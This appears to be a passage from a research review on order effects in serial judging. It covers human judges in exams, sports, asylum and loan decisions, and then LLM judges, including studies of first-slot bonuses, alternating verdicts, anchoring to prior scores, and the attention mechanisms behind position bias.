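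The bolder group wasn't necessarily more accurate either. Its members all saw the same performance, but nine called it bad, nine average and three good. *In the real world, people prefer their last whisky* suggests that people who judge something alone each invent their own standard, which would explain why the verdicts varied so widely.

### The same exam, first or fifth

The two oral exam experiments that Unkelbach and Memmert describe test the main prediction directly, because they follow good and poor performances separately. The tapes show real university exams that people agreed were good or poor, and the same tape came either first or fifth. The judges were 85 students in one experiment and 16 professors who gave such exams themselves in the other.

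Students and professors both graded good exams lower when they came first than when they came fifth, and poor exams higher. Across the two experiments, good exams got an A in 11.5% of cases when they came fifth and never when they came first. Poor exams got an F in 30.6% of cases when they came fifth and 22.4% when they came first. A general preference for later candidates can't explain this, since poor exams got worse grades when they came later. The sample of 16 professors is too small to show whether expertise makes the effect larger or smaller.

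### Showing judges the range first

If judges hold back because they don't know the range, showing it to them should help. Fasold, Memmert and Unkelbach tested this with youth handball coaches in *A theory-based intervention to prevent calibration effects in serial sport performance evaluations* (2015). Each coach graded 20 videos of children aged 11 and 12 from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst), and the videos were put in a new random order for each coach. Some coaches graded a dribbling course and others a short gymnastics exercise. Before starting, about half the coaches watched the two best and two worst performances from an earlier test.

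The table shows how often coaches gave a 1.0 or a 5.0.

| | First ten videos | Last ten videos |
|---|---|---|
| Dribbling, no preview | 2 of 150 (1.3%) | 8 of 150 (5.3%) |
| Dribbling, with preview | 11 of 150 (7.3%) | 9 of 150 (6.0%) |
| Gymnastics, no preview | 5 of 130 (3.8%) | 9 of 130 (6.9%) |
| Gymnastics, with preview | 15 of 130 (11.5%) | 14 of 130 (10.8%) |

Only coaches without the preview avoided extreme grades in the first ten videos. For gymnastics, the early shortage of extreme grades narrowly missed statistical significance. The shortage also disappeared when Fasold and colleagues counted the second-best and second-worst grades as extreme. They argue that a judge who gives one of those grades still has a more extreme grade available, so the theory doesn't predict that judges will avoid them. If they are right, judges avoid only the best and worst grades early on, rather than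 shrinking early marks smoothly towards the middle as in the formula above.

Earlier experiments had suggested that judges need nine or ten verdicts to settle on a scale. Comparing the first ten marks with the last ten can't show whether the preview removed that period or only shortened it.

### Explanations that look backwards

Other theories explain compressed early marks by what judges have already seen, without any worry about what is to come. Parducci's range-frequency theory, from the 1960s, is one. Part of it is that a judge places each candidate between the worst and the best in view:

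range value = (candidate − worst) / (best − worst)

The other part is the candidate's rank among the rest. Unkelbach and Memmert accept the theory as a description of the judge's rule, but that rule alone can also compress early marks. Suppose a judge starts with a remembered range of 0 to 10, while the day's candidates run only from 3 to 8. A good candidate with a quality of 7 has a range value of 0.7 at first and 0.8 once the judge has switched to the day's range. A poor candidate with a quality of 4 drops from 0.4 to 0.2. Early marks are therefore closer to the middle even if the judge doesn't care about consistency.

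Decision by sampling works in a similar way but uses only ranks. The judge compares a candidate with whatever examples are at hand and counts how many it beats. A referee can compare the first foul of a match only with remembered fouls, including some terrible ones, and a nasty foul may be worse than 70 out of 100 of those. Later in the match, the same foul may be worse than all four so far that day, so it looks more serious.

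Both theories can explain the oral exams. They can also explain the handball result, because a coach who has just watched the best and worst children no longer needs to compare the first child with every player in memory. But they don't predict the difference between people expecting one gymnast and people expecting eight, since both groups had seen the same thing. The small 2012 experiment that found this difference is therefore the main evidence for calibration over the other two theories. Unkelbach and Memmert themselves call it suggestive. The other theories might still explain the difference if people expecting a whole series call a wider range of gymnasts to mind.

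*Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) suggests a simpler explanation. Uncertain people tend to avoid extreme answers, and judges are presumably least certain at the start. But both groups in the gymnastics experiment were equally new to the task, so this alone doesn't explain why one group held back more.

A wish for consistency does not always push verdicts towards the middle, either. Plonsky, Chen and colleagues, in *Motivational Drivers for Serial Position Effects in High-Stakes Legal Decisions*, suggest that legal decision makers come to favour whichever side is more likely to subject their decisions to scrutiny.

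### Comparing each newcomer with those before

Bruine de Bruin's explanation also depends on earlier candidates, but it predicts a rising trend in marks rather than compression. Judges compare each newcomer with earlier candidates and pay most attention to what is new. Marris (2005) quotes her in *Compete last, finish first*: "did the last one have this neat new thing?" Judges give less weight to the earlier candidate's own special features. Antipov and Pokryshevskaya trace the idea to the psychologist Amos Tversky, and add that performers in prestigious contests have more unique strengths than unique weaknesses. Each newcomer therefore seems a little better than the last.

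In a poor field, the new features would mostly be faults, and marks should fall. The decision scientist Dan Ariely gave Marris this reason to doubt that late candidates generally gain.

The oral exams don't rule out contrast as an explanation. A good exam heard fifth has strengths that the earlier ones lacked, and a poor one has new faults, so the grades could spread out even without calibration. *Do People Avoid Extreme Judgments in the Beginning?* (Zorn and Unkelbach, 2023) revisited the question, treating calibration and contrast as competing explanations.

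One way to test these explanations is to look at how long the effect lasts. Calibration should be over after about ten verdicts, whereas a trend driven by comparison can continue to the end. The steady rise in Eurovision and skating scores fits comparison better. Researchers could also vary what judges expect, by showing them all the same four candidates and then telling half that the fifth is the last and the other half that fifteen more will follow. Calibration predicts that judges who think the fifth candidate is the last will give it more extreme marks, while the backward-looking theories predict no difference between the groups.

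### A judge who has read every candidate

If calibration works as Unkelbach and Memmert describe, an LLM judge that scores candidates in a batch should not hold back from extreme marks at the start, because its prompt contains every candidate. The handball coaches who saw the preview were in a partly similar position. Unkelbach and Memmert cite preliminary evidence that the effect also disappeared when examiners graded only after seeing every exam, but they warn that judges may not revise their first impressions enough.

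Range-frequency theory and decision by sampling lead to the same prediction if the model compares each candidate with the others in the prompt. If it instead relies on a general standard learned in training, its marks might be compressed, but by the same amount at every position in the list.

Under Bruine de Bruin's explanation, a language model could still show an order effect. Marks should rise through a strong list and fall through a weak one if the model compares each candidate only with those before it, but this trend should disappear if it compares each candidate with all the others.

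A test would have the model judge a strong candidate first in one run and later in another, do the same with a weak candidate, keep the other candidates fixed, and use a scale with several grades. If both candidates got higher marks when judged first, or both got lower marks, that would be a shift, like the first-slot bonus that Li and Ding estimated for Claude Haiku 4.5. If the strong candidate got a lower mark when judged first and the weak candidate got a higher one, that would be compression, which the calibration account does not predict here.

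## How the previous candidate changes the next verdict

A candidate's result can also depend on who came immediately before, at any point in the series. An average pianist may sound worse after a brilliant one, which is called contrast, or better, which is called assimilation.

After a coin has landed heads three times, many people expect tails, although heads is as likely as before. This mistake is called the gambler's fallacy. A judge who makes it expects a weak candidate after a strong one and is reluctant to give the same verdict several times in a row.

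Suppose five pianists play in turn and would usually get 6, 9, 6, 3 and 6 out of ten, where 5 is a pass. The third and fifth are equally good, but the third plays right after the best pianist and the fifth right after the worst.

| | Third pianist (usually 6, plays after the 9) | Fifth pianist (usually 6, plays after the 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Below 6 | Above 6 |
| Assimilation | Above 6 | Below 6 |
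| Gambler's fallacy | Below 6 | Above 6 |

Contrast and the gambler's fallacy can predict the same marks, but their predictions differ when a pianist who usually gets a 9 follows one who passed with a 6. A judge who expects the verdict to change after a pass would lower the second pianist's mark a little, while a judge who compares the two pianists would raise it. Researchers seldom know what mark a candidate would usually get, so they can seldom use such cases to tell the two effects apart.

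The gambler's fallacy and contrast also differ in timing. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) explains that a judge with the fallacy expects a weaker case before seeing it, while contrast occurs only after the judge has seen both cases. A list of verdicts doesn't show what the judge expected. The fallacy can also cause contrast, if a judge who expects a weak performance then hears it as weak.

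### Gymnastics and diving

Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner (2006), in *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison*, found assimilation in gymnastics at the 2004 Olympics. Gymnasts tended to score higher when the previous gymnast had performed well and lower when the previous gymnast had performed poorly. They favour the explanation that a judge who first sees two gymnasts as alike then notices more similarities, which pulls the marks together, while a judge who first sees a difference notices more differences, which pushes the marks apart.

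In the laboratory, researchers varied how alike two gymnasts seemed, for example by giving them the same nationality or different ones. *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores* (Kramer, 2017) reports that perceived similarity produced assimilation and perceived difference produced contrast. *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Sequential Judgments* (Haar, 2004) reports the same pattern when people graded two students' exams, with assimilation the stronger effect.

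The Olympic result may have a simpler explanation. The order in 2004 was not random, as Joustra and colleagues point out and Damisch and colleagues acknowledged. If a coach sends out gymnasts who deserve 9.0, 9.2, 9.4 and 9.6 in that order, each score correlates perfectly with the one before, even if the judges ignore the previous gymnast.

Later studies of gymnastics found no predecessor effect. Rotthoff (2015), in *(Not Finding a) Sequential Order Bias in Elite Level Gymnastics*, found that scores did not depend on the previous performer, although coaches may have influenced that order too. Joustra and colleagues studied finals in which the order was drawn by lot. When the previous gymnast scored one standard deviation higher, the next gymnast's execution score was 0.013 standard deviations lower, with a margin of error of about 0.055, which rules out all but a small effect in either direction.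 Gymnastics changed its scoring system after 2004, so the judges in Athens may still have behaved differently.

Kramer expected to find assimilation in synchronised diving as well, since the divers look alike and perform many of the same dives. In an Olympic final, a computer draws the order of the eight pairs for the first round, and the order stays the same in later rounds. Eleven judges score each dive immediately. Using all eight finals from 2012 and 2016, Kramer compared each judge's score for a dive with the score the same judge had given the previous dive.

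When Kramer analysed each round separately, the correlation between consecutive scores was negative in six of the eight diving events, between −0.19 and −0.36, and zero in the other two. The correlations over whole events were positive, which looks like assimilation, but divers attempt harder dives in later rounds and score lower, so high scores cluster early and low scores cluster late. Kramer concluded that diving judges show contrast, perhaps because judging synchronisation means looking for differences. That explanation came after the result, and the theory could also have explained a positive correlation.

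The evidence for contrast is also weaker than it looks. The best pair is always followed by a weaker one, and the worst by a better one. With eight pairs in random order, this produces an average correlation of about −1/7, or −0.14, even if the previous pair has no effect on the judges. The average across the eight events is −0.21, which is close to that.

Each event also has only one draw, no matter how many judges and dives it includes. If the draw happens to alternate strong and weak pairs, the scores will alternate in every round even if the judging is perfect.

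### Asylum judges, loan officers and umpires

Chen and colleagues studied yes-or-no verdicts and had far more data. They asked whether, after accounting for the merits of each case, people are less likely to say yes if they said yes to the previous one.

The first group studied was 357 American immigration judges, who made about 150,000 asylum decisions between 1985 and 2013. Courts assign cases to judges at random, and judges generally take them in the order they were filed. If a war sends many strong cases to a court at once, neighbouring cases become more alike, which would hide any tendency for one grant to make the next less likely, rather than create one.

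The loan officers took part in an experiment in India that other economists had designed. In each session, an officer read six old loan applications in random order and approved or rejected each one. Some officers earned money for every approval, whether the loan was good or bad ("flat" pay), while others earned more for correct decisions.

In baseball, when the batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through a set zone and a ball if it missed. Cameras record where each pitch went, so Chen and colleagues could check whether about 1.5 million calls were correct.

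All three groups tended to alternate:

| | Drop in the chance of a yes after a yes | Largest drop in a narrower group |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum judges | 0.5 percentage points | 3.3 points, for similar cases on the same day |
| Loan officers, flat pay | 8 points | 23 points, for officers who approve 30–70% of loans |
| Umpires (a strike counts as yes) | 0.9 points | 3.5 points, for pitches near the edge of the zone |

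The overall figure for asylum judges could be due to chance. It is small partly because many judges grant or refuse nearly every applicant from certain countries, whatever came before. The 3.3-point figure comes from excluding those judges and comparing only cases that reached the court by the same route.

A drop of this kind changes verdicts in both directions. If a judge approves a share a of all cases, and the drop is d, then:

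share of verdicts changed = 2 × d × a × (1 − a)

If half of all cases are approved and the drop is 10 points, 5% of verdicts change, split evenly between mistaken rejections and mistaken approvals. Chen and colleagues estimate that the order changed 1.6% of asylum decisions in the narrower group and 9% of decisions by the loan officers in the table's last column.

### Why they might alternate

Chen and colleagues adapt a model by the economist Matthew Rabin to show how the gambler's fallacy could produce these results. In the model, the judge treats cases as if they were drawn without replacement from a small urn. Suppose the urn holds ten cases, five of them good. After one good case, four of the remaining nine are good, so the judge's estimate of the chance of another falls from 50% to 44%. After two, it falls to three in eight, or 38%. The judge then weighs this expectation against the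 evidence in the case.

The expectation should therefore matter most when the evidence is unclear, and it did. When the pitch was obvious, umpires were only 0.2 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had just called one. A longer streak should also have more influence. Umpires were 1.0 percentage point less likely to call a strike after a ball and then a strike than after two balls, and 1.3 points less likely after two strikes.

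Asylum judges alternated three times as strongly when two consecutive applicants had the same nationality. Judges with more than eight years on the job alternated about a third as much as newer judges. Loan officers alternated less if they spent longer on a file, and hardly at all, on average, when they were paid for accuracy. Officers on flat pay had no financial reason to reject anyone, so the 8-point effect may overstate what happens when officers care about the answer.

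Another problem with the loan experiment is that some alternation was correct. Most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so three of the other five loans were good if the previous one was good, and four if it was bad. Chen and colleagues reply that the officers didn't know this, and that those with more money at stake would have exploited it more, not less. The drop was still 7 points after allowing for whether the current loan was good.

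Asylum judges who had granted one of their last two cases were less likely to grant the next if the grant was the more recent of the two. A private quota would not explain this, because under a quota only the number of recent grants should matter, not their order. The loan officers did not show this pattern, so a quota is harder to rule out for them.

Umpires alternated more after correct calls than after mistakes, which suggests they weren't trying to make up for a bad call against one team. They are also unlikely to be still working out a standard, because the rules define the strike zone. A wish to look balanced to outsiders can't easily explain why the loan officers alternated, since nobody outside the experiment would learn the order of their decisions. It could still explain why umpires did, since they alternated slightly more in front of the largest crowds, although that difference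 could be chance.

Chen and colleagues could not rule out one explanation, that judges contrast each case with the one before it. If they do, an outstanding case should hurt the next applicant's chances more than a barely successful case would, even though both were approved. Among asylum judges and loan officers, the quality of the previous case made no reliable difference once Chen and colleagues accounted for its verdict. But their measures of quality were imperfect, and the verdict may have captured quality better. A judge with the gambler's fallacy might also react more strongly to a clearly good case.

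Radbruch and Schiprowski (2024), in *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, found evidence for contrast in about 29,000 interviews for a German study grant and 8,000 for jobs at a consulting company. Other evaluators had independently rated the same candidates, which gave a better measure of the previous candidate's quality than the interviewer's own verdict.

Candidates who followed a yes were about 15% less likely to get a yes for the grant, and 40% less likely at the company. A stronger predecessor hurt a candidate more when the two were similar, for example in gender or field of study. Strength on one criterion mainly lowered the next candidate's rating on that same criterion, which fits a comparison between the two people better than a general expectation that a weak candidate will follow a strong one. Radbruch and Schiprowski accept that a more complicated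 version of the gambler's fallacy could explain some of these results.

These results fit poorly with the idea that similarity leads to assimilation. In the gymnastics laboratory, shared nationality was meant to make marks more similar. Among asylum judges, shared nationality made the negative dependence stronger, and among interviewers, similar candidates suffered more from each other. Perhaps assimilation occurs only when a judge actively looks for similarities, and belonging to the same category isn't enough.

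### What a random draw leaves in place

A random order gives every candidate roughly the same chance of a difficult predecessor. Among eight diving pairs, each pair other than the favourites has a one in eight chance of diving straight after them. If judges contrast the two, the pair that follows the favourites still loses marks in that final, even though the order was random.

The unfairness is also easy to miss. When the order is random, candidates in each slot follow strong and weak predecessors about equally often over many contests. A study that compares average marks by slot can therefore show no difference, even though individual results still depend on who went before. To detect the effect, researchers need to compare equally good candidates who followed different people.

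Drawing the order only once makes luck matter more. In men's diving, a pair drawn to dive right after the favourites keeps that slot for all six rounds. If the order were redrawn each round, the chance of following them every time would fall from one in eight to one in 262,144. Kramer suggests redrawing, but notes that some divers would then get less time to prepare between dives than others. Most pairs would still follow the favourites at some point, but the aim would be to spread the disadvantage more evenly.

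Letting judges revise their marks does not reliably remove this effect either. Interviewers for the study grant finalised their ratings only after meeting all twelve candidates, but the previous candidate still influenced those ratings.

### What to expect from an LLM judge

The simplest prediction from these studies is that an LLM judge in batch scoring will be less likely to accept a candidate right after accepting another, as Li and Ding estimated for Claude Haiku 4.5. The effect should be largest for borderline candidates and when adjacent candidates resemble each other. It should disappear in pointwise judging, where the prompt contains no previous candidate.

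With a model, researchers could also separate contrast from the gambler's fallacy more directly than they can with people. They could keep the previous candidate's text and change only the recorded verdict from "accept" to "reject". If the next verdict changes, the model is responding to the recorded one. To test for contrast, they could then keep the recorded verdict and replace the text with a stronger candidate's.

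The direction of the effect is much less certain than its existence. Essay marking is probably the human task closest to what an LLM judge does, and studies of it conflict. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* describes early experiments that found a contrast effect, in which the same mediocre essays got higher marks after poor essays than after good ones. Those experiments mostly used untrained raters who marked few essays, and the paper's own study found assimilation. Radbruch and Schiprowski also cite research in which physicians tended to repeat their previous decision.

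Explanations for contrast effects in humans may not apply to a model. Radbruch and Schiprowski think interviewers compare each candidate with the people who come to mind most easily, usually including the previous candidate. A model that scores candidates in a batch could instead compare each one with the whole field and give the previous one no special weight.

A language model could show the gambler's fallacy if it has learned from human writing that good and bad cases ought to alternate. But a language model works by continuing the text so far, so four earlier acceptances may make a fifth more likely. Its verdicts would then assimilate to earlier ones, even if it compared the candidates perfectly well.

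## When a language model scores candidates one after another

After accepting one candidate, a language model can become less likely to accept the next, as asylum judges and umpires do. The best evidence is Li and Ding's experiment, in which three models judged 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 each made 6,000 accept-or-reject decisions. All three saw the same 200 orders, so differences in ordering can't explain differences between the models.

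Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance. This gap of 6.4 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9) appeared throughout the list.

Two other factors affect that comparison. As with the eight diving pairs, a candidate can't follow itself, so the proposals that come after an accepted one are slightly weaker on average. With 30 proposals, this can produce a gap of at most 1/29, or 3.4 points, which is too small to explain the result. Differences in strictness between batches instead hide part of the effect. In a lenient batch, the judge accepts most proposals, so acceptances tend to follow acceptances.

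### The model, term by term

Li and Ding's log-odds model allows for both problems:

log-odds of acceptance = quality + effect of earlier verdicts + first-slot effect + leniency of the batch

Each proposal has a single quality value, which is the same in every batch. The second term adds a fixed amount if the judge accepted the previous proposal and nothing if it rejected it. For GPT-5.4-mini and Claude, the statistical model also includes the verdicts two and three proposals back, because this fitted their verdicts better.

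The first proposal has no predecessor, so the statistical model treats it as if it followed a rejection and adds a separate effect for the first slot. That effect therefore compares the first proposal with one that comes right after a rejection, not with the average later proposal.

Leniency is a random amount that applies to a whole batch. Every batch contained the same 30 proposals, so stronger or weaker competition can't explain why some batches were stricter. The cause must be either the order of the proposals or chance variation in the model's output.

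| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals accepted | 68.6% | 67.5% | 56.7% |
| Effect of accepting the previous proposal | −0.53 | Negative | −1.06 |
| Effect of verdicts further back | None clear | Clear three verdicts back | −0.38 (two back), −0.31 (three back) |
| First-slot effect | −0.53 | Borderline | +1.88 |
| Leniency (standard deviation) | 0.67 | 1.08 | 0.65 |

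If Gemini would accept a proposal half the time after a rejection, the log-odds of acceptance are 0. After an acceptance, the coefficient lowers them to −0.53, which is a probability of 1 / (1 + e^0.53), or 37%. The same coefficient lowers a 90% chance only to 84%.

Claude's coefficients add up over a streak. A proposal with a 50% chance of acceptance after three rejections would have a 15% chance after three acceptances, because the coefficients sum to −1.75.

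Leniency can matter even more. When GPT-5.4-mini scores a batch one standard deviation more leniently than usual, the same proposal's chance rises from 50% to 75%, and when it scores a batch one standard deviation more strictly, the chance falls to 25%.

Gemini's first-slot effect makes little difference to which proposals it accepts, despite the large estimate in the table. The effect almost exactly equals the penalty for following an acceptance, and most of Gemini's later proposals do follow one. In a simulated batch of six equally good proposals, the first has a 66% chance of acceptance and the others about 69%. Li and Ding call the first-slot effect statistically significant only for Claude. GPT-5.4-mini's estimate is borderline and too uncertain to establish the effect's direction.

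### Predicting new batches

To check the model, Li and Ding collected 100 new batches in new orders. They kept the old coefficients, simulated the verdicts 500 times, and compared the simulations with the real verdicts on 36 quantities, 12 per judge. Each quantity was the frequency of a combination, such as a rejection followed two places later by an acceptance.

Of the 36 real values, 34 fell inside their 95% prediction intervals. The intervals were only 1.3 to 5.5 percentage points wide, so the predictions were precise enough to test the model. Both misses involved GPT-5.4-mini, which accepted a candidate two or three places after a rejection slightly more often than predicted.

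The check is good evidence that the model captures how verdicts follow one another on this task, but weaker evidence about the rest of the model. The new batches contained the same 30 proposals, and none of the 36 quantities isolates the first slot or compares strong proposals with weak ones.

### Comparison with human judges

The previous verdict affects these models in the same direction as asylum judges, loan officers and umpires. Gemini's raw gap of 6.4 points is larger than any of the drops for asylum judges or umpires, and a little smaller than the 8 points for loan officers on flat pay. Verdicts before the most recent one also affect Claude, as they do umpires, who were less likely to call another strike after two strikes in a row than after one.

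As with the asylum judges, a quota doesn't explain Claude's pattern, because an acceptance three places back counts less than a third as much as the latest one.

Human judges alternate most on borderline cases. Li and Ding's model can't test whether LLM judges do the same, because it assumes a fixed shift in log-odds, which changes probabilities most when they are near 50%.

Explanations based on anticipation fit this experiment poorly, because all 30 proposals are in the prompt before the model writes its first verdict. The effect could still come from a learned habit of alternating verdicts or from comparing neighbouring texts. The coefficients can't separate these two explanations, because the previous verdict and the previous text always belong to the same proposal.

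The scores for the first slot match the human evidence less well. Results from the Japanese piano competition suggested that the first few candidates would do slightly worse. Gemini does score the first proposal about three points lower than the rest, but Claude scores it far higher.

### How to test for compressed early marks

Li and Ding's model uses the same effect of going first for every proposal, so it can't show whether the judges give less extreme verdicts on the proposals they see first.

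Comparing percentages could easily give the wrong answer. Suppose that, right after a rejection, Claude would accept a weak proposal 20% of the time and a strong one 80% of the time. The first-slot bonus raises these rates to 62% and 96%. The gap shrinks from 60 points to 34, which looks like compression, although the bonus is the same for both proposals in log-odds.

A better analysis would let quality count for more or less in the first slot:

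first-slot log-odds = average quality + c × (quality − average quality) + first-slot effect + leniency of the batch

As in the formula for human judges, a c below 1 would mean compression. The existing data would allow a rough estimate of c. Each proposal came first in about seven of the 200 batches, which is too few to assess proposals individually but enough to compare the stronger half with the weaker half. Including the second and third slots would triple the data.

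Graded marks would make a better test, and Li and Ding suggest that a different version of their model could handle them.

### Earlier verdicts or earlier texts

Xie and Alanwar separated the effect of earlier verdicts from the effect of the other texts by editing a model's answer partway through. They used five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The models rated the harm in social media comments and graded short science answers, with 25 items per prompt. Xie and Alanwar stopped each model just before its verdict on one item, changed something earlier, and checked whether the verdict changed.

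Replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7–23% of decisions. Replacing the other items' texts while keeping the verdicts changed 9–26%, so both affect decisions to a similar degree.

The first verdict was the most stable. When Xie and Alanwar kept an item in place and reordered most of the others, the decision on that item changed 4.0% of the time in the first slot, compared with about 10–12% in the other slots they tested. This is consistent with earlier verdicts influencing later ones, since the first verdict has none before it.

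Order can also affect scores when the model sees no earlier grades. Frohmann and colleagues gave their models an answer form with a placeholder for each candidate's grade, then measured the probability the model assigned to each possible grade at each placeholder. No grade could depend on an earlier one, but reordering the candidates still changed the scores.

Some of Xie and Alanwar's figures imply that a model's verdicts shift toward its earlier ones, the reverse of what Li and Ding found. Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, flagged about 31% of comments as harmful in ordinary batches. Setting all its earlier verdicts to the most harmful level changed 54% of its decisions. Removing every flag would have changed only about 31%, so many comments must have gained one. Qwen3-4B flagged about 60%, and setting its earlier verdicts to the least harmful level changed 62% of its decisions. Only about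 40% of comments had no flag to begin with, so many others must have lost theirs.

This arithmetic assumes that the edited comments were typical of the rest. Xie and Alanwar also warn that the models would not produce such uniform verdicts on their own, and they draw no conclusions from these edits. A weaker effect of the same kind could still exist in Li and Ding's data. If many earlier acceptances made later ones more likely, the batch would look lenient, and the model's estimate of leniency might include this effect.

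*AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) provides older evidence that contrast with earlier texts can affect a text's score. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa2-13B scored documents for relevance in batches, and they generally gave later documents lower scores when the documents at the start of the batch were highly relevant.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested the arrangement most like a skating panel, with one item per message. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready for use. They judged each item either on its own or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts, which in the main conditions were 90% "yes" or 90% "no". The history shifted the chance of a "no" by about five points on average, and five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty. The shift was about twice as large for items on which the model's answers varied even without a history.

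The direction of that shift is unclear. Temkit describes it as a move towards the earlier verdicts, but the average bias score is negative, and Temkit defines the score so that such a move would be positive. The histories also consisted of clearly good or clearly bad items, so the texts changed along with the verdicts. The experiment is better evidence that history affects the model's judgments than of the direction of the effect.

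### A score from an earlier round

An LLM judge may also see an earlier verdict on the same text, for example when a system revises an answer until it passes. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an earlier score pulls the new one towards it. Eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, where 4 was a pass. The prompt presented the text with no history, with a note that it was a revision, or with that note plus an attempt number and a prior score.

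The prior score was a random number below 4 and the text never changed, so a judge that assessed only the text would have given the same average score in all three conditions. The table compares prompts that included a prior score with prompts that had no history.

| Judge | Change in mean score | Change in standard deviations | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
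| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

The fall in mean score was statistically clear for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. The two increases in pass rate could be chance.

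These scores are weaker evidence of assimilation to a prior score than they first appear. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 when it also included a prior score. A prior score of 1.0 had about the same effect as one of 3.9. On a summary, by contrast, GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score. Every prior score was a failing one, so the models may have reacted to being told that the text had failed. Testing high prior scores would help settle this, because assimilation predicts that they would raise the new scores.

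A second experiment gives better evidence. GPT-4.1 sorted 219 marketing campaign messages into three compliance categories, with and without a wrong label added to the prompt, picked at random from the two available. Adding the label cut its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. The share of messages to which it gave that same wrong label rose from 11.4% to 18.7%, which accounts for nearly all the lost accuracy. If the extra text had just made the model less accurate in general, the new errors should have been split between the two wrong labels.

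Kapetanovic and colleagues also told GPT-4.1 to ignore the earlier verdict. This instruction removed the average loss of accuracy on the messages, but the summary's score still fell by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without it. Asking the model to reason step by step increased the fall to 0.63 points.

Assimilation here is compatible with the negative effect that Li and Ding found. A real earlier score is evidence about the text being judged, and nobody told the judges that these scores were random, whereas the verdict on one proposal gives no comparable evidence about the next.

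### Larger models and other tasks

Li and Ding used cheaper models that are much weaker than the strongest available in late 2026, and they caution that the pattern is specific to these three judges and this task. Even these three judges differ in their memory and in how they score the first slot.

Larger models tend to be less sensitive to what else is in the prompt. When Xie and Alanwar put the same comments and science answers into new random batches, 11–22% of decisions changed for models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and 6–15% for models with 14 to 32 billion. New batches change the other items as well as the order, so these figures overstate the effect of order alone.

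*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that when a 3-billion-parameter model judged several criteria in one prompt, it was more lenient, by an amount that depended on position. The effects were smaller for a 20-billion-parameter model. In Temkit's conversations, the shift was 0.34 standard deviations for GPT-4.1 Nano and 0.17 for GPT-5.2. It was 0.22 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.17 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, but this last difference could be due to chance.

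Sensitivity to prior scores doesn't follow that pattern. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, one of the stronger models in that experiment, had the largest drop in both mean score and pass rate, while two of the three Llama models showed almost no change in either.

The task matters at least as much as the model. Xie and Alanwar's smaller models changed only 3–4% of their decisions on the easy task of predicting star ratings from reviews. In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (2026), GPT-5-mini decided which studies to include in five research reviews. Judging the studies in batches instead of one at a time changed 1.3% to 14.0% of its decisions, depending on the research review.

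When a current frontier model judges ambiguous candidates in one prompt, its score for each will probably still depend somewhat on what came before it. The published coefficients are a poor guide to how large this effect will be, and the large bonus that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the first candidate is little reason to expect the same from a newer Claude. Anyone who relies on such a judge would need to shuffle their own candidates and estimate the effects again.

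## When a language model reads the whole list and then ranks it

When a model scores candidates one after another, its earlier verdicts account for part of the order effect. In listwise ranking, the model names its first candidate before it has written any verdict. If order affects that choice, the cause must be how the model processes the prompt.

In most of the human contests, contestants who appeared late had an advantage, but on the *Great British Bake Off*, the contest most like listwise ranking, the first dish did better. Experiments with language models have found both patterns, and also a third in which candidates at both ends of the list do better than those in the middle.

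### Why order matters inside a model

A language model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises these vectors over many layers. In the step called attention, each token takes in information from other tokens. The weight that token i gives to token j is

weight(i, j) ∝ exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d), for j ≤ i

Here q and k are vectors that the model computes for each token, and d is the number of entries in each vector. The larger the product qᵢ · kⱼ, the more token i draws on token j.

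In causal attention, the condition j ≤ i means that a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. If a prompt contains four résumés, the vectors for the first contain nothing about the other three, while the vectors for the fourth can reflect a comparison with all of them. The model writes its ranking after the last résumé, so the ranking can draw on all four, but the vectors for earlier résumés were computed with less of the list available. The model resembles a judge who takes notes on the first pianist before hearing the second.

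Order also enters through position encoding. Most models use a rotary version, which turns each q and k by an angle proportional to the token's place in the prompt. In two dimensions, the product becomes

qᵢ · kⱼ = |q| |k| cos(φ + (i − j) × ω)

where φ is the angle between the two vectors before turning and ω is the extra angle per token. The product therefore depends on how far apart the tokens are. Real vectors combine many such rotations at different speeds. These tend to cancel out over long distances, so nearby tokens usually get more weight.

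Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, point out that only causal attention and rotary encoding respond to order, because the model's other operations treat a token the same way wherever it stands. They think causal attention favours text far from the end of the prompt, which helps early candidates, while rotary encoding favours text near the end, which helps late ones.

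Wang and colleagues, who call their explanation a hypothesis, tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question. They moved that document through the list, once with the model running normally and once with attention between documents switched off, so that only the position encoding could favour some slots. The results mostly fitted their explanation, except at the last slot. But the test covered only one small model, and switching off attention between documents also stops the model from comparing them.

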